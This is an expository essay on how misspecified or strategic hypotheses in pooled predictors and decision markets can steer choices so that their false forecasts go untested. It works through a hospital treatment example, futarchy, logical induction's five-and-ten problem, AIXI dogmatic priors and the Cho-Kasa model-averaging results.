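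If S's weight is 0.375 and the next patient does not recover under A, the weight rises to 0.66 and the hospital returns to B. If the patient recovers, the weight falls to 0.04, and the hospital is unlikely to return to B. Across all possible sequences of patients, the hospital ends up staying with B slightly more than half the time.

The log odds follow a random walk, with a step of random size for each patient. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe such a walk with no average drift. If a coin is fair and the only two hypotheses give heads probabilities of 25% and 75%, both are equally wrong, and the weights swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. In the hospital, the walk does drift, in a direction that depends on whether the weight of S is above or below 4/9. Luck matters most near this threshold,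 and further away the drift usually outweighs it.

### Testing the premises

The argument requires five conditions: the pooled forecast affects the choice, the rivals' errors differ between actions, only the chosen action can be scored, the predictor contains a hypothesis like S, and that hypothesis has enough weight to change the decision. Each row below changes one condition and keeps the rest of the example the same.

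| Change to the example | First choice | Average change in the log odds of S against G |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | +0.08 |
| A coin toss picks the treatment | A or B | −0.71 |
| G is also right about B | A | −1.50 |
| The hospital learns how the patient would have done under both | B | −1.42 |
| S puts A at 15% instead of 5% | A | −0.77 |
| S starts with a weight of 0.4 | A | −1.50 |

S loses in every changed version, so the example is fragile. The premises are not equally demanding, though.

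The first and third hold for almost any system that acts on its own forecasts. They are also the two conditions that *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives for the same incentive among human experts. In its example, a manager uses market prices to choose between two candidates. An expert knows that candidate A's price is wrong and should be $0.70, but has nothing to add about B, who is the better candidate. If the manager hires B, the expert makes no money. The expert can profit by correcting A's price and pushing B's below $0.70, so that the manager hires A. The trade on B costs nothing, because the market cancels all bets on a candidate who isn't hired.

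Both premises can also hold partly. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study a learner whose own actions produce its evidence. They prove that its beliefs end up concentrated on the hypotheses with almost the smallest average error, where the average counts each action by how often the learner has taken it:

$$K(i, \sigma) = \sum_a \sigma(a) \, D(q_a \,\|\, p_{ia}).$$

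Here $\sigma(a)$ is the share of the time the learner has taken action $a$. In the hospital, S's error on A is about 18 times G's error on B, so S does better than G only if the hospital gives A to fewer than about one patient in 19. Occasionally giving A for reasons unrelated to the forecasts, such as a shortage of B, could be enough to defeat S. A hypothesis with a smaller error on A would last longer.

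The premise about rivals' errors is stricter than it looks. S gains because G overrates B, and the hospital chooses B partly for the same reason. At equal weights, the hospital gives B only if G puts it above 45%. A hypothesis also gains from influencing the choice only if it leads the hospital to an action that the hypothesis forecasts better than its rivals do.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives an example in which this fails, adapted from earlier work by the economist Yaw Nyarko. A seller has two hypotheses about demand, both wrong, and each recommends a different price. At the price the first recommends, the first predicts a profit of 1, the second predicts a loss of 3, and the true result is a loss of 1.3. The first is off by 2.3 and the second by 1.7, so the seller's trust moves to the second. At the price the second recommends,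 trust moves back to the first. If these are the only two prices, the seller switches between them forever, and each hypothesis loses weight whenever the seller charges the price it recommends.

### Would a large predictor contain S?

S has to be right about B and far too pessimistic about A. At equal weights, it must put A below 10%. A predictor with thousands of hypotheses may well include one like this, but it may also include one with the opposite mistake. Suppose the hospital adds a third hypothesis that puts A at 95% and B at 30%, and gives all three equal weight. The pooled forecast for A rises to 57%, against 37% for B, and the hospital gives A. The decision therefore depends on whether the hypotheses that are right about B are, on weighted average, too pessimistic about A. That pattern could arise by chance, or from a strategic hypothesis that lowers its forecast for A whenever it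 expects to do well on B.

Adding a true hypothesis does not reliably help either. In the first version of the hospital example, a hypothesis that was right about both treatments would eventually have won, because it gained slightly on its rival under the worse treatment. Now suppose T puts A at 70% and B at 30% but starts with a weight of only 1%, while G and S share the rest equally. The hospital gives B at first. T and S make the same forecast for B, so T never gains on S, no matter how many patients receive B. If G's weight falls to almost nothing, T will have about 2% of the total, and it needs more than 38% to switch the hospital to A.

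Economists call a situation like this a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo explain that people in one have beliefs that fit everything they observe but may be wrong about actions they never take. *Which misspecifications persist* makes the related point that a new model can't displace the current one unless it better explains the results of the actions people are already taking. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of learners who choose their own actions, the mistake can last indefinitely even when the truth is among the possibilities from the start.

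### Steering with less weight

Most hypotheses in a large predictor will have far less weight than the threshold of 4/9. But several hypotheses with the same forecasts count as one, so nine copies of S with 5% each would be enough. The threshold is also lower when the decision is closer. A hypothesis with a weight of 1% that cuts its forecast for A from 70% to zero lowers the pooled forecast by 0.7 percentage points. That can change the decision only if A is ahead by less than 0.7 points, which may be rare for any one patient but happens now and then in a hospital that makes thousands of such decisions.

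A strategic hypothesis could also gain with less weight than S needs. When S's weight falls to 0.375, its usual forecasts no longer lead the hospital to B. But if it forecast 1% for A and 35% for B, the pooled forecast would be just over 44% for each, with B slightly ahead. The low forecast for A wouldn't count against it, because the hospital doesn't give A. B's true rate is 30%, so the high forecast for B would reduce its gain, but only by 0.006 per patient. The log odds would still move towards S by 0.077 per patient. With larger exaggerations, a hypothesis could keep gaining down to a weight of about 0.29. Below that, it would have to overestimate B's rate by more than G does. Choosing these forecasts would also require quite precise knowledge of G's forecasts and weight, because if A came out ahead after all, a forecast of 1% for A would be disastrous.

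### What simulated forecasters learned

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested whether learning programs would discover this kind of distortion. In their simulations, a decision-maker picks one of two urns, hoping for a good one. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn are red, compared with one third in a bad urn. The decision-maker starts with a probability that each urn is good. A program sees these probabilities, draws a ball from one urn and reports new probabilities. The decision-maker then picks the urn with the higher reported probability.

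The program's reward is the log score of its report on the chosen urn minus the log score of the previous report. A hypothesis's log weight changes by the same quantity, except that the pooled forecast takes the place of the previous report. The program has new information only about the urn it drew from, so it gains only if the decision-maker picks that urn. It learned by slightly adjusting its reports in whichever direction had raised its reward.

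In most runs a single program learned to report honestly, although it could have earned more by lying. In some, it learned to report honestly on the urn it had drawn from and to give too low a probability for the other, which Wang and Pfeiffer call "trash-talking". It did this only after drawing a red ball, because a blue ball makes its own urn look worse and the program would then have to understate the other urn's probability much more to change the decision. Small steps towards that lie lose money, even though the full lie would earn more, because the decision-maker still picks the other urn and the program is penalised for its false report.

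This is the same kind of threshold as in the hospital, and it seems to protect systems that learn by small steps. It protects a Bayesian predictor less, because Bayes' rule reweights hypotheses that already exist. S forecasts 5% from the start, so it never has to pass through 60% or 30%.

When three programs reported in turn, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns and took most of the reward. The other two corrected it, and the final reports were nearly as accurate as honest ones. That is encouraging, but the later programs could see the earlier reports and had a reason to fix them. G is a fixed pair of numbers, so it cannot make such corrections for the hospital.

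### Why Demski called this case "more muddy"

Demski did not explain why the results without a side channel are "more muddy", but a comparison with the diagnostic log suggests some reasons.

In the log example, M caused the event that its rivals had predicted poorly. S can't change how well either treatment works, so it can gain only from mistakes its rivals already make. Its expected gain is therefore about 1/35 of M's, which was about 0.76 on the first round. Demski's conclusion that the winning hypotheses make events as unpredictable as possible also doesn't apply here, because recovery is no harder to forecast under B than under A.

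It is also harder to say that S did anything wrong. M's message had a traceable effect, but S only made two forecasts, one right and one wrong, and a hypothesis that was simply mistaken would have made the same two. S even makes the predictor more accurate about B, improving the pooled forecast from 40% to 30%.

### Steering and useful exploration

A decision-maker can be right to try an action whose results one hypothesis predicts better than the others do. Vaniver began to question whether the problem is really a fault when thinking about systems that choose which data to collect next. Parts of such a system might compete to have it collect the data they predict best.

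Suppose B really cures 95% of patients, and replace S with a hypothesis X that correctly predicts recovery rates of 70% for A and 95% for B. G still predicts 50% for B. The pooled forecast is now 70% for A and 72.5% for B, so the hospital gives B. The log of X's weight rises by 0.17 per patient on average, and the recovery rate rises from 70% to 95%. This meets the definition of steering because X's forecasts changed the choice and X gained from the change, even though the hospital should welcome the result.

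X changed the decision through its forecast for B, which the hospital tests with the next patient. If B's true rate were still 30%, the first failure would cut X's weight from 0.5 to 0.09, and the hospital would go back to A. S changed the decision through its forecast for A, which the hospital doesn't test. Forecasts that are too optimistic about an action therefore tend to be corrected, but forecasts that are too pessimistic do not.

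One way to tell the two cases apart is to replace a hypothesis's forecasts with the true probabilities and see whether the decision changes. The decision stays the same for X, but for S the hospital switches to A, so S's influence came from its error. The human expert in the hiring example also fails this test, despite knowing something useful about candidate A, because the manager would have hired B if the expert had left B's price alone. The hospital can't run the test from its own records, because it would need to know how well treatment A works, and it can only learn that by giving A to some patients.

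## Forecasts that keep an action from being tested

An *untested forecast* is about an action that nobody takes, so no outcome ever counts for or against it. S's forecast of 5% for treatment A in the two-treatment hospital is an example. Adding T, a hypothesis that was right about both treatments, did not help when T had only 1% of the weight. T seems more likely to succeed with a larger share, but it can still fail.

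### A ratio that never moves

Suppose the three hypotheses start with these weights.

| | Weight | Chance of recovery under A | Chance of recovery under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (correct) | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| G | 0.3 | 70% | 50% |
| S | 0.6 | 5% | 30% |
| Pooled forecast | | 31% | 36% |

The hospital gives B. S and T make the same forecast for B, so the odds of S over T stay at 6 to 1 however many patients receive it. Only G's weight relative to the other two changes. Each recovery under B multiplies G's odds relative to them by 5/3, because G forecast 50% and they forecast 30%. Each failure multiplies those odds by 5/7.

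Let $r$ be the product of these factors so far. If we scale the weights so that T has weight 1, then S has weight 6 and G has weight $3r$. The pooled forecast for A is proportional to $1 + 2.1r$, and the forecast for B to $2.1 + 1.5r$. The hospital switches to A when $r$ is above about 1.83.

Two recoveries in a row are enough, since they raise $r$ to 2.78. Recoveries under B lead the hospital to drop it because they favour G, which also predicts that A works well. T therefore depends on a run of misleading results that makes G look better than it is.

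With a true recovery rate of 30%, the average value of the next factor is $0.3 \times 5/3 + 0.7 \times 5/7 = 1$, so $r$ neither rises nor falls on average. By *Ville's inequality*, if a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero and has no average tendency to rise or fall, the chance that it ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$. The chance that $r$ ever reaches 1.83 is therefore at most 55%, so there is at least a 45% chance that the hospital never tries A. The actual chance that it never tries A is higher, about 57%, because $r$ moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold when it crosses it.

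If the hospital does try A, the first patient has a 70% chance of recovering. A recovery cuts the odds of S over T from 6 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, and the hospital will probably stay with A. If the patient doesn't recover, the odds rise to 19 to 1. The hospital then goes back to B and won't try A again unless $r$ exceeds 7.25, which is now the threshold.

T could do better by misstating its forecasts. If it forecast 91% for A and zero for B, the pooled forecasts would be 33.1% and 33.0%, and the hospital would give A. The absurd forecast for B would not reduce T's weight, because nobody would test it. T would lose some weight relative to G by exaggerating about A, but on average it would still gain heavily on S. So a strategic hypothesis might correct the hospital's choice here, although it would take a large risk. If the first patient did not recover, T's weight would fall from 10% to about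 1%.

### The futarchy exploit

In the same way, prediction markets can keep a policy from being tested if a government uses them to make decisions, as in Robin Hanson's proposal for futarchy. Suppose traders bet on an index of national prosperity in two markets. Bets in one market count only if the government adopts a new policy, and bets in the other count only if it does not. The government chooses the option whose market has the higher price and refunds all bets in the other market.

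Suppose the index would be 60 with the policy and 50 without it. A rich trader who dislikes the policy bets against it in the "adopt" market until the price falls below 50. The government drops the policy and returns the trader's money, which the trader can then use to block the next proposal. Some writers on futarchy call this the *futarchy exploit*.

The bets on what the policy would do are never scored, so the market pays the trader nothing. Any profit comes from outside the market. For example, the trader may own a business that the policy would have taxed. The only cost is having money tied up for a while.

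A rich trader who sincerely but wrongly expected a disaster would block the policy as effectively as one who planned to block it. If S, G and T were traders with 60, 30 and 10 dollars who divided their money in proportion to their beliefs, the prices would equal the pooled forecasts in the hospital example, and S would keep A off the wards while betting honestly.

Other traders can counter the manipulator by buying in the "adopt" market. If they push the price above 50, the government adopts the policy, the index reaches 60 and the manipulator loses money. These traders get refunds if they fail, so trying costs them little. But the side with more money wins, whether or not it is right. In an ordinary market, a trader who keeps making bad bets goes broke and loses influence. Here that happens only if the bad bets fail to block the policy, and traders who were right about a blocked policy don't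 get any richer.

### The five-and-ten problem

The same problem appears in a puzzle about an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants as much money as possible, and it chooses by comparing what it expects to get if it takes each bill. If it wrongly expects to get nothing by taking the ten, it will take the five and never discover that its expectation was wrong.

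The version of the puzzle that most resembles the hospital uses *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, if there is no quick way to calculate a very distant digit of π, 10% is a reasonable probability that it is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed the method in *Logical Induction*. It treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Simple computer programs trade the shares, while a slow process proves theorems to determine which shares pay out. The prices count as a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader that runs reasonably fast and can risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer can produce such prices in principle, though very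 inefficiently, and that the prices come to reflect many kinds of mathematical pattern.

An agent is a computation, so the statement "the agent takes the ten" can have a price before the agent has finished choosing. Suppose the prices imply a 90% chance that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten. Taking the ten is then worth one dollar on average, so the agent takes the five.

A trader can support this false belief by buying one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" and selling 0.9 shares of "the agent takes the ten". At the prices above, the sale raises exactly enough to cover the purchase, so the trade costs nothing.

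| What happens | Trader's profit |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the ten and gets nothing | 10 cents |
| The agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars | −90 cents |
| The agent takes the five | 0 |

As long as the agent takes the five, the trader keeps all its money. A trader that correctly makes the opposite bet gains nothing either. Since no trader is missing out on a profit, the definition of a logical inductor gives no reason for the price to change. Sustaining the false belief takes only a trader with a fixed betting rule and enough money, which it could have made on unrelated statements about arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm, so this is a problem with one way of using logical induction more than with the method itself.

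An older version of the puzzle has no traders, and the agent looks for proofs instead. If it finds a proof that "if I take the ten, I get nothing", it takes the five. Taking the five makes the statement true, because logicians count any if-statement as true when its first half is false. The proof is therefore valid, even though it leads the agent to the wrong choice.

### Dogmatic priors

A predictor may not escape the trap even if it considers every possible hypothesis. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, is about as close to such a predictor as anyone can define. Its hypotheses are all the environments a computer program could simulate. It gives more starting weight to those with shorter programs, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computing power.

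AIXI's starting weights (its *prior*) depend on the lengths of programs, and so on the choice of programming language. In ordinary prediction this choice matters little, since evidence eventually outweighs it. But Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that it can matter permanently when the agent's actions determine what evidence it gets. For almost any fixed way of behaving, there is a prior, which they called *dogmatic*, under which AIXI behaves that way and never learns better.

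Suppose we want an AIXI agent to do nothing forever. We give 1% of the prior weight to the usual mixture of all computable environments and 99% to another hypothesis. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but predicts zero reward forever after the agent does anything else.

If total future reward ranges from 0 to 1, the agent estimates that acting is worth at most 0.01. If doing nothing is worth 0.2, the agent does nothing. While it does nothing, the 99% hypothesis and the rest of the mixture make identical forecasts, so their odds stay at 99 to 1, just as the odds between S and T stay at 6 to 1. The true environment is in the mixture, but the agent never collects the evidence that would favor it, because the 99% hypothesis's prediction of zero reward for acting is never scored. No hypothesis is strategic here, and none gains weight.

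The theorem requires that a program can compute the behaviour, since otherwise the threatening hypothesis would not be among AIXI's hypotheses. The agent's estimate of the behaviour's value must also stay above the small weight left for all other hypotheses. If the estimated value of doing nothing fell below 0.01, the agent might try another action and discover that the threat was false.

Leike and Hutter also chose the prior to produce the result. A more natural programming language would give some weight to a hypothesis that predicts punishment for acting, but probably a similar weight to one that predicts a reward, and the two could largely cancel out. In the hospital, a hypothesis that is too optimistic about A can offset S in the same way. The result therefore shows that including every computable hypothesis isn't enough to rule out the problem, but not that a typical prior is dogmatic.

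In all three theories, the false forecast survives without its hypothesis gaining any weight, so the problem is broader than steering, in which a hypothesis gains weight by influencing the choice. In the hospital, S gains weight relative to G by steering, and its false forecast also survives while its lead over T stays the same.

### What a choice reveals

*Confounding* can also make a price that depends on an action misleading, even if every trader's beliefs are reasonable. People with high vitamin D levels have a much lower death rate than people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to exercise more, so comparing the two death rates exaggerates the benefit of taking vitamin D. In symbols, $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action})$, the chance of the outcome given that somebody took the action, can be very different from $P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{action}))$,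 the chance if we step in and make the action happen.

Anders_H's essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) applied this distinction to futarchy. Traders who get a refund unless the government takes an action will pay according to the probability of an outcome given that the government chooses that action. A government that wants to know the effect of its decision needs the probability of the outcome under an intervention that sets the action.

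Hanson had been discussing the problem for years under the name *decision selection bias*. In a post with that title, he imagines traders betting on a company's share price if the company keeps its chief executive and if it fires them. The board knows more than the traders. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two equally likely situations.

| | Share price if the board keeps the chief executive | Share price if it fires them |
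|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 140 | 130 |
| Situation 2 | 60 | 110 |
| Average | 100 | 120 |

The traders don't know which situation they are in, so as far as they can tell, firing the chief executive is better, by 120 to 100. But they expect the board to know and to choose correctly. The board will keep the chief executive only in situation 1, so a bet that counts only if the chief executive stays is worth 140, while a bet that counts only after a firing is worth 110. Judging by the prices, keeping the chief executive therefore looks better. Every trader is right, and every bet that counts pays out fairly, but anyone who read the prices as the effects of the two decisions would rank the decisions in the wrong order.

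The hospital doesn't have this problem as long as its choice depends only on the predictor, because the choice of B then reveals nothing new about the patient. S's forecast for A is just false. If doctors sometimes overruled the predictor and saved A for patients who looked strong, there would also be confounding, and A's record would look too good.

Hanson accepts the bias but thinks it is usually small. The post calls its example a worst case, and most of the many other possible share-price patterns it shows do not reverse the order. Hanson also argues that the two kinds of probability differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't reflect, so the board should trade in the market itself, or let the prices decide, at a time everyone knows in advance.

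### The coin market

The blogger Dynomight disagreed, arguing that putting the market in charge doesn't fix the problem. Dynomight's thought experiment has two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin, and when trading ends, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Those contracts pay a dollar if the coin lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

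Bolton Bailey set this up on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and added a rule that the organiser would reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the end. The price of coin B soon rose to about 90 cents, although everyone knew it was slightly less likely to land heads than coin A.

The traders were behaving sensibly, because anyone who bought coin B below a dollar before the reveal could make money and could not lose any. If coin B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises to a dollar, the organiser flips it, and a person who bought at 90 cents makes 10 cents. If it is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back.

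The experiment showed that a price can be far above the probability it appears to represent, and that two prices can be in the wrong order, even when the market determines the decision. It did not show the market leading to a bad decision. By the end of trading, everyone knew which kind of coin B was, and the prices reflected that. Choosing by the final prices gives heads about 84% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping coin A.

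Dynomight acknowledged this and proposed a harder version, which Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, analyses. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser ends the market immediately, and the same chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. Half the time, then, the decision comes before the reveal. A contract on coin B at price $U$ pays 59 cents on average in that half. In the other half it pays a dollar if B is the heads coin and gives back $U$ if it is not. A fair price therefore satisfies

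$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41\,U),$$

which gives about 74 cents. If the market ends early, the organiser flips the worse coin.

In Dynomight's example, that mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But the same calculation with other numbers shows that coin B would have the higher price whenever its chance of being the heads coin was above about 43%. The organiser's decision not to flip coin A could then lower the chance of heads by almost 17 points.

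Hanson agrees that acting on such prices would be a mistake, but thinks the problem arises when new information arrives after traders set prices and before the organiser decides. An organiser who isn't sure when to decide could open a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. That seems right for the coins, where the organiser controls the timing. A government would find this harder, because some traders will always expect others to learn something before the market closes.

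Another reply is that a refund protects only buyers whose own bids don't decide which coin is chosen. Someone who pushes coin B into the lead just before trading ends can't infer that others have found out it is the heads coin, because nobody else put it there, so that person should sell. This is a good reason to expect better prices near the end of trading, but not earlier. In Bailey's market, buyers were safe because they knew that the reveal was coming.

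Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem completely. Suppose a market prices one coin, which the organiser flips only if the final price is high enough. Two traders might agree about how likely that is and what would happen in that case, and disagree only about how the coin would land if it were flipped after a low price. Since traders get refunds when the price is low, any payout formula gives both the same expected return, so they will pay the same price and their disagreement won't affect it. One commenter pointed out that this may not matter when there is a second market for the other choice, because a government only needs to make the right decision, not get every price right.

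### The bronze bull

A more recent critic of futarchy argues that traders can create the confounding themselves, even without a trick coin or a board that knows more than they do. The critic's example is a plan to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would be a waste of money, but traders might believe that a market would approve it only if the economy was strong, and that rejecting it would be a sign of hard times.

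Suppose national welfare will be 100 if the economy is strong and 50 if it is weak, with equal chances, and the bull would reduce either figure by 5. If approval indicates a 70% chance of a strong economy, a bet on welfare given approval is worth $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 50 - 5 = 80$. If rejection indicates a 30% chance, a bet given rejection is worth 65. The prices favour the bull by 15 points, although it would lower welfare by 5. With these figures, the bull wins if approval is more than 55% likely in a strong economy and less than 45% likely in a weak one.

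The critic calls such a belief a superstition because nothing about bulls makes it true. Traders could just as well believe that governments build bulls in desperation. But once a belief like this is widespread, a trader who ignores it loses money. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, in which people coordinate on something irrelevant.

The difficulty with the example is that if the price is 80 for approval and 65 for rejection, the government will approve the bull whether the economy is strong or weak. Traders can foresee this, so they learn nothing about the economy from the approval. For approval to be a sign of a strong economy, the decision has to be uncertain while people trade, and some of them must have information that will move the prices later. Hanson's advice about timing is meant to remove these conditions.

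The bull can still be built. If approval is certain and reveals nothing, welfare given approval is worth $75 - 5 = 70$. Rejection never happens, so no outcome tests the belief that it would be a sign of hard times, and the price of welfare given rejection can stay at 65. Because 70 is more than 65, the government builds the bull every time. The confounding has now turned into an untested forecast, and the belief about rejection plays the same role as S's forecast for treatment A.

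Some philosophers would question whether it is a mistake to act on what a choice reveals. According to evidential decision theory, people should take whichever action would be the best news. The critic replies that policies should be chosen for their effects, and that a country that adopts policies because they are good news will end up poorer than one that adopts policies that work. That reply seems hard to dispute in the case of bronze bulls.

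There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like proposed car features. Bets counted only if Ford tested the feature in market research. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that high prices were roughly accurate but that low and middle prices were much too optimistic. Features whose price fell below its starting level never reached the target for customer interest.

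The critic suspects confounding, since traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising features. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also learned that Ford had not shown some of these features to customers, and may have cancelled the bets on them. If it did, traders had little reason to correct a price that was too high. The prices fit either explanation, and Ford's records can't show how customers would have reacted to features they never saw.

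## Economic models in which a worse hypothesis displaces a better one

The hospital's false forecast about treatment A survives because nobody tests it. Economists have found that a worse hypothesis can end up with almost all the weight even when people test every forecast. In *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (2016; published in the American Economic Review in 2017), Cho and Kasa prove this for a predictor with two hypotheses about the price of an asset. The title refers to the saying that bad money drives out good.

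### A price that depends on its own forecast

The price of a share depends partly on its dividend and partly on what people expect the share to be worth next. Cho and Kasa write this as

$$p_t = \delta z_t + \alpha E_t p_{t+1} + \sigma \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in period $t$, $z_t$ is the dividend (measured from its average), $E_t p_{t+1}$ is the forecast of the next price, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The constant $\delta$ sets the size of the dividend's direct effect, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The feedback parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast affects the price. If $\alpha$ is 0.96, raising the forecast by a dollar raises today's price by 96 cents.

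Dividends change slowly. On average, each one is $\rho$ times the one before, where $\rho$ is also between 0 and 1. If everybody knew the price equation, the price would be a fixed multiple of the dividend, $\delta/(1-\alpha\rho)$, plus noise.

The forecasters in the model don't know the equation, so they pool two hypotheses. In both, the price is a multiple of the dividend, plus noise. Under the constant hypothesis, the multiple never changes, so each new observation moves the estimate less than the last. Under the drifting hypothesis, the multiple changes slightly at random in every period, so the estimate relies more on recent data and never settles. If the constant hypothesis had all the weight, its estimate would converge to the correct multiple.

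Let $\pi$ be the weight of the drifting hypothesis, $b_1$ its estimate of the multiple, and $b_0$ the constant hypothesis's estimate. The pooled forecast of the next price is $\rho[\pi b_1 + (1-\pi) b_0]z_t$. Substituting this into the price equation gives

$$p_t = \big\{\delta + \alpha\rho\,[\pi b_1 + (1-\pi) b_0]\big\}\, z_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t.$$

The expression in curly brackets is the actual multiple, and it depends on both estimates. Cho and Kasa's simulations use $\alpha = 0.96$ and $\rho = 0.99$, with $\delta$ chosen so that the correct multiple is 1. Suppose the constant hypothesis's estimate has already reached 1 and the drifting hypothesis's estimate is 1.2.

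| Weight of the drifting hypothesis | Actual multiple | Error of the constant hypothesis | Error of the drifting hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 1.095 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 1.190 | 0.190 | 0.010 |

The drifting hypothesis is wrong by 0.2 when it has no weight. When it has all the weight, its estimate raises the actual multiple to 1.19, so the estimate is almost right and the constant hypothesis has the large error. The drifting hypothesis forecasts better on average when $\alpha\rho\pi$ is above a half, which in this example requires a weight above about 0.53. If $\alpha\rho$ is below a half, it doesn't forecast better on average at any weight.

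The drifting hypothesis is more like M, which gained weight by writing in the diagnostic log, than like S. It makes prices more volatile, which hurts its own forecasts a little and its rival's a lot. Unlike M, it uses no log and is an ordinary statistical formula with no strategy.

### Why the volatile state tends to win

Each hypothesis forecasts better when it already has most of the weight, so the weights could settle at either end. Cho and Kasa prove that the two ends are not equally stable. Let $T_1$ be the number of periods, out of the first $T$, in which the drifting hypothesis's weight is within some small distance of one, and let $\sigma_v^2$ be the amount of drift that it assumes (the variance of the change in the multiple each period). Then

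$$\lim_{\sigma_v^2 \to 0}\ \lim_{T \to \infty} E\!\left[\frac{T_1}{T}\right] = 1.$$

If the assumed drift is small enough, the drifting hypothesis has nearly all the weight nearly all the time in the long run, however little it started with. The theorem requires strong feedback ($\alpha\rho > 1/2$), normally distributed noise, and forecasters who ignore the effect of their forecasts on the price.

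The proof uses large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an unusual run of events falls as the run gets longer. Cho and Kasa use it to compare the bad luck needed to leave each state.

The calm state, in which the constant hypothesis has most of the weight, ends only when a run of shocks pushes that hypothesis's estimate away from the correct multiple. The drifting hypothesis adapts to the new prices faster, so it forecasts better for a while and gains weight. The less drift it assumes, the less noisy its estimate is, and the smaller the constant hypothesis's error has to be for the drifting hypothesis to gain weight.

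The model leaves the volatile state only if the weight on the drifting hypothesis falls below 0.53. This requires a long run in which the constant hypothesis forecasts better by luck, and such runs remain rare even when the assumed drift is tiny. Moves into the volatile state therefore become much more likely than moves out of it.

The theorem is strongest near the limit it describes, where the drifting hypothesis does the least harm. With $\sigma_v^2 = 0.0005$, price volatility is 93.3% higher when the drifting hypothesis has all the weight than when it has none. The increase is 41.7% with $\sigma_v^2 = 0.0001$ and 13% with $\sigma_v^2 = 0.00001$. In the limit itself, the two hypotheses become the same and the extra volatility disappears.

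Cho and Kasa also ran 10,000 simulations of 2,000 periods for each of three drifts, starting from equal weights. The drifting hypothesis had won by the end in more than 80% of runs with the smallest drift, but in only about 60% with the largest. If a period is a month, 2,000 periods is 167 years. So luck has a good deal of influence on which hypothesis wins on any practical timescale.

To test whether the result depends on offering only two options, Cho and Kasa tried a simplified version with a single hypothesis that estimates the amount of drift. They asked how strongly one forecaster should react to new data, given how strongly everybody else reacts. Strong reactions by others make prices more volatile, which makes a strong reaction the best choice for the individual too. The individual's best reaction matches everybody else's when each forecast error moves estimates by between 10% and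 15% of the error. Nobody can then do better alone by assuming less drift. However, their numerical method was poorly suited to finding the alternative in which nobody reacts at all.

### A grain of doubt

In *Model averaging and persistent disagreement*, Cho and Kasa (2017) assign the two hypotheses to separate forecasters, and a policymaker pools their forecasts. If the policymaker fully trusts the forecaster who believes the world is stable, prices settle into the calm equilibrium. But even "a grain of doubt" leads the policymaker to rely on the other forecaster, and prices then make large swings away from that equilibrium.

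Cho and Kasa's example is relevant to Daniel K's worry about giving every consistent hypothesis some non-zero weight, because the policymaker in it does better by ruling a hypothesis out. But the policymaker would have to know which hypothesis to rule out, and ruling out drift would be a mistake in an economy where the multiple did change.

The companion paper finds that the forecasters would need centuries of data to detect their errors. In the earlier paper, Cho and Kasa explain that the forecaster who believes in a constant multiple can blame the extra volatility on the rival's influence. The one who believes in drift would have to notice that the multiple always returns to the same average, and the statistical tests for this are weak when it returns slowly. Thousands of observations may not be enough to reject the belief in drift with much confidence.

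### Weaker feedback and better hypotheses

Cho and Kasa were trying to explain an earlier result from *Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Evans, Honkapohja and colleagues. That paper pooled a constant and a drifting hypothesis in a market where producers choose output before they know the price, so price forecasts affect later prices. In its simulations, the weight eventually goes to one hypothesis or the other. Weak feedback from forecasts to prices favours the constant hypothesis, which is consistent with the true equilibrium. With strong feedback, the drifting hypothesis often wins, even if the constant one starts with a substantial weight.

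In these two models, the forecast affects the price directly. *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) gives an example closer to the hospital one, because the pooled hypotheses determine a decision. A central bank wants to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Under one of its hypotheses, higher inflation reduces unemployment. Under the other, inflation has no effect on unemployment, so the bank should aim for zero inflation. In this example, only unexpected inflation actually reduces unemployment, and the bank gains nothing by aiming for higher inflation.

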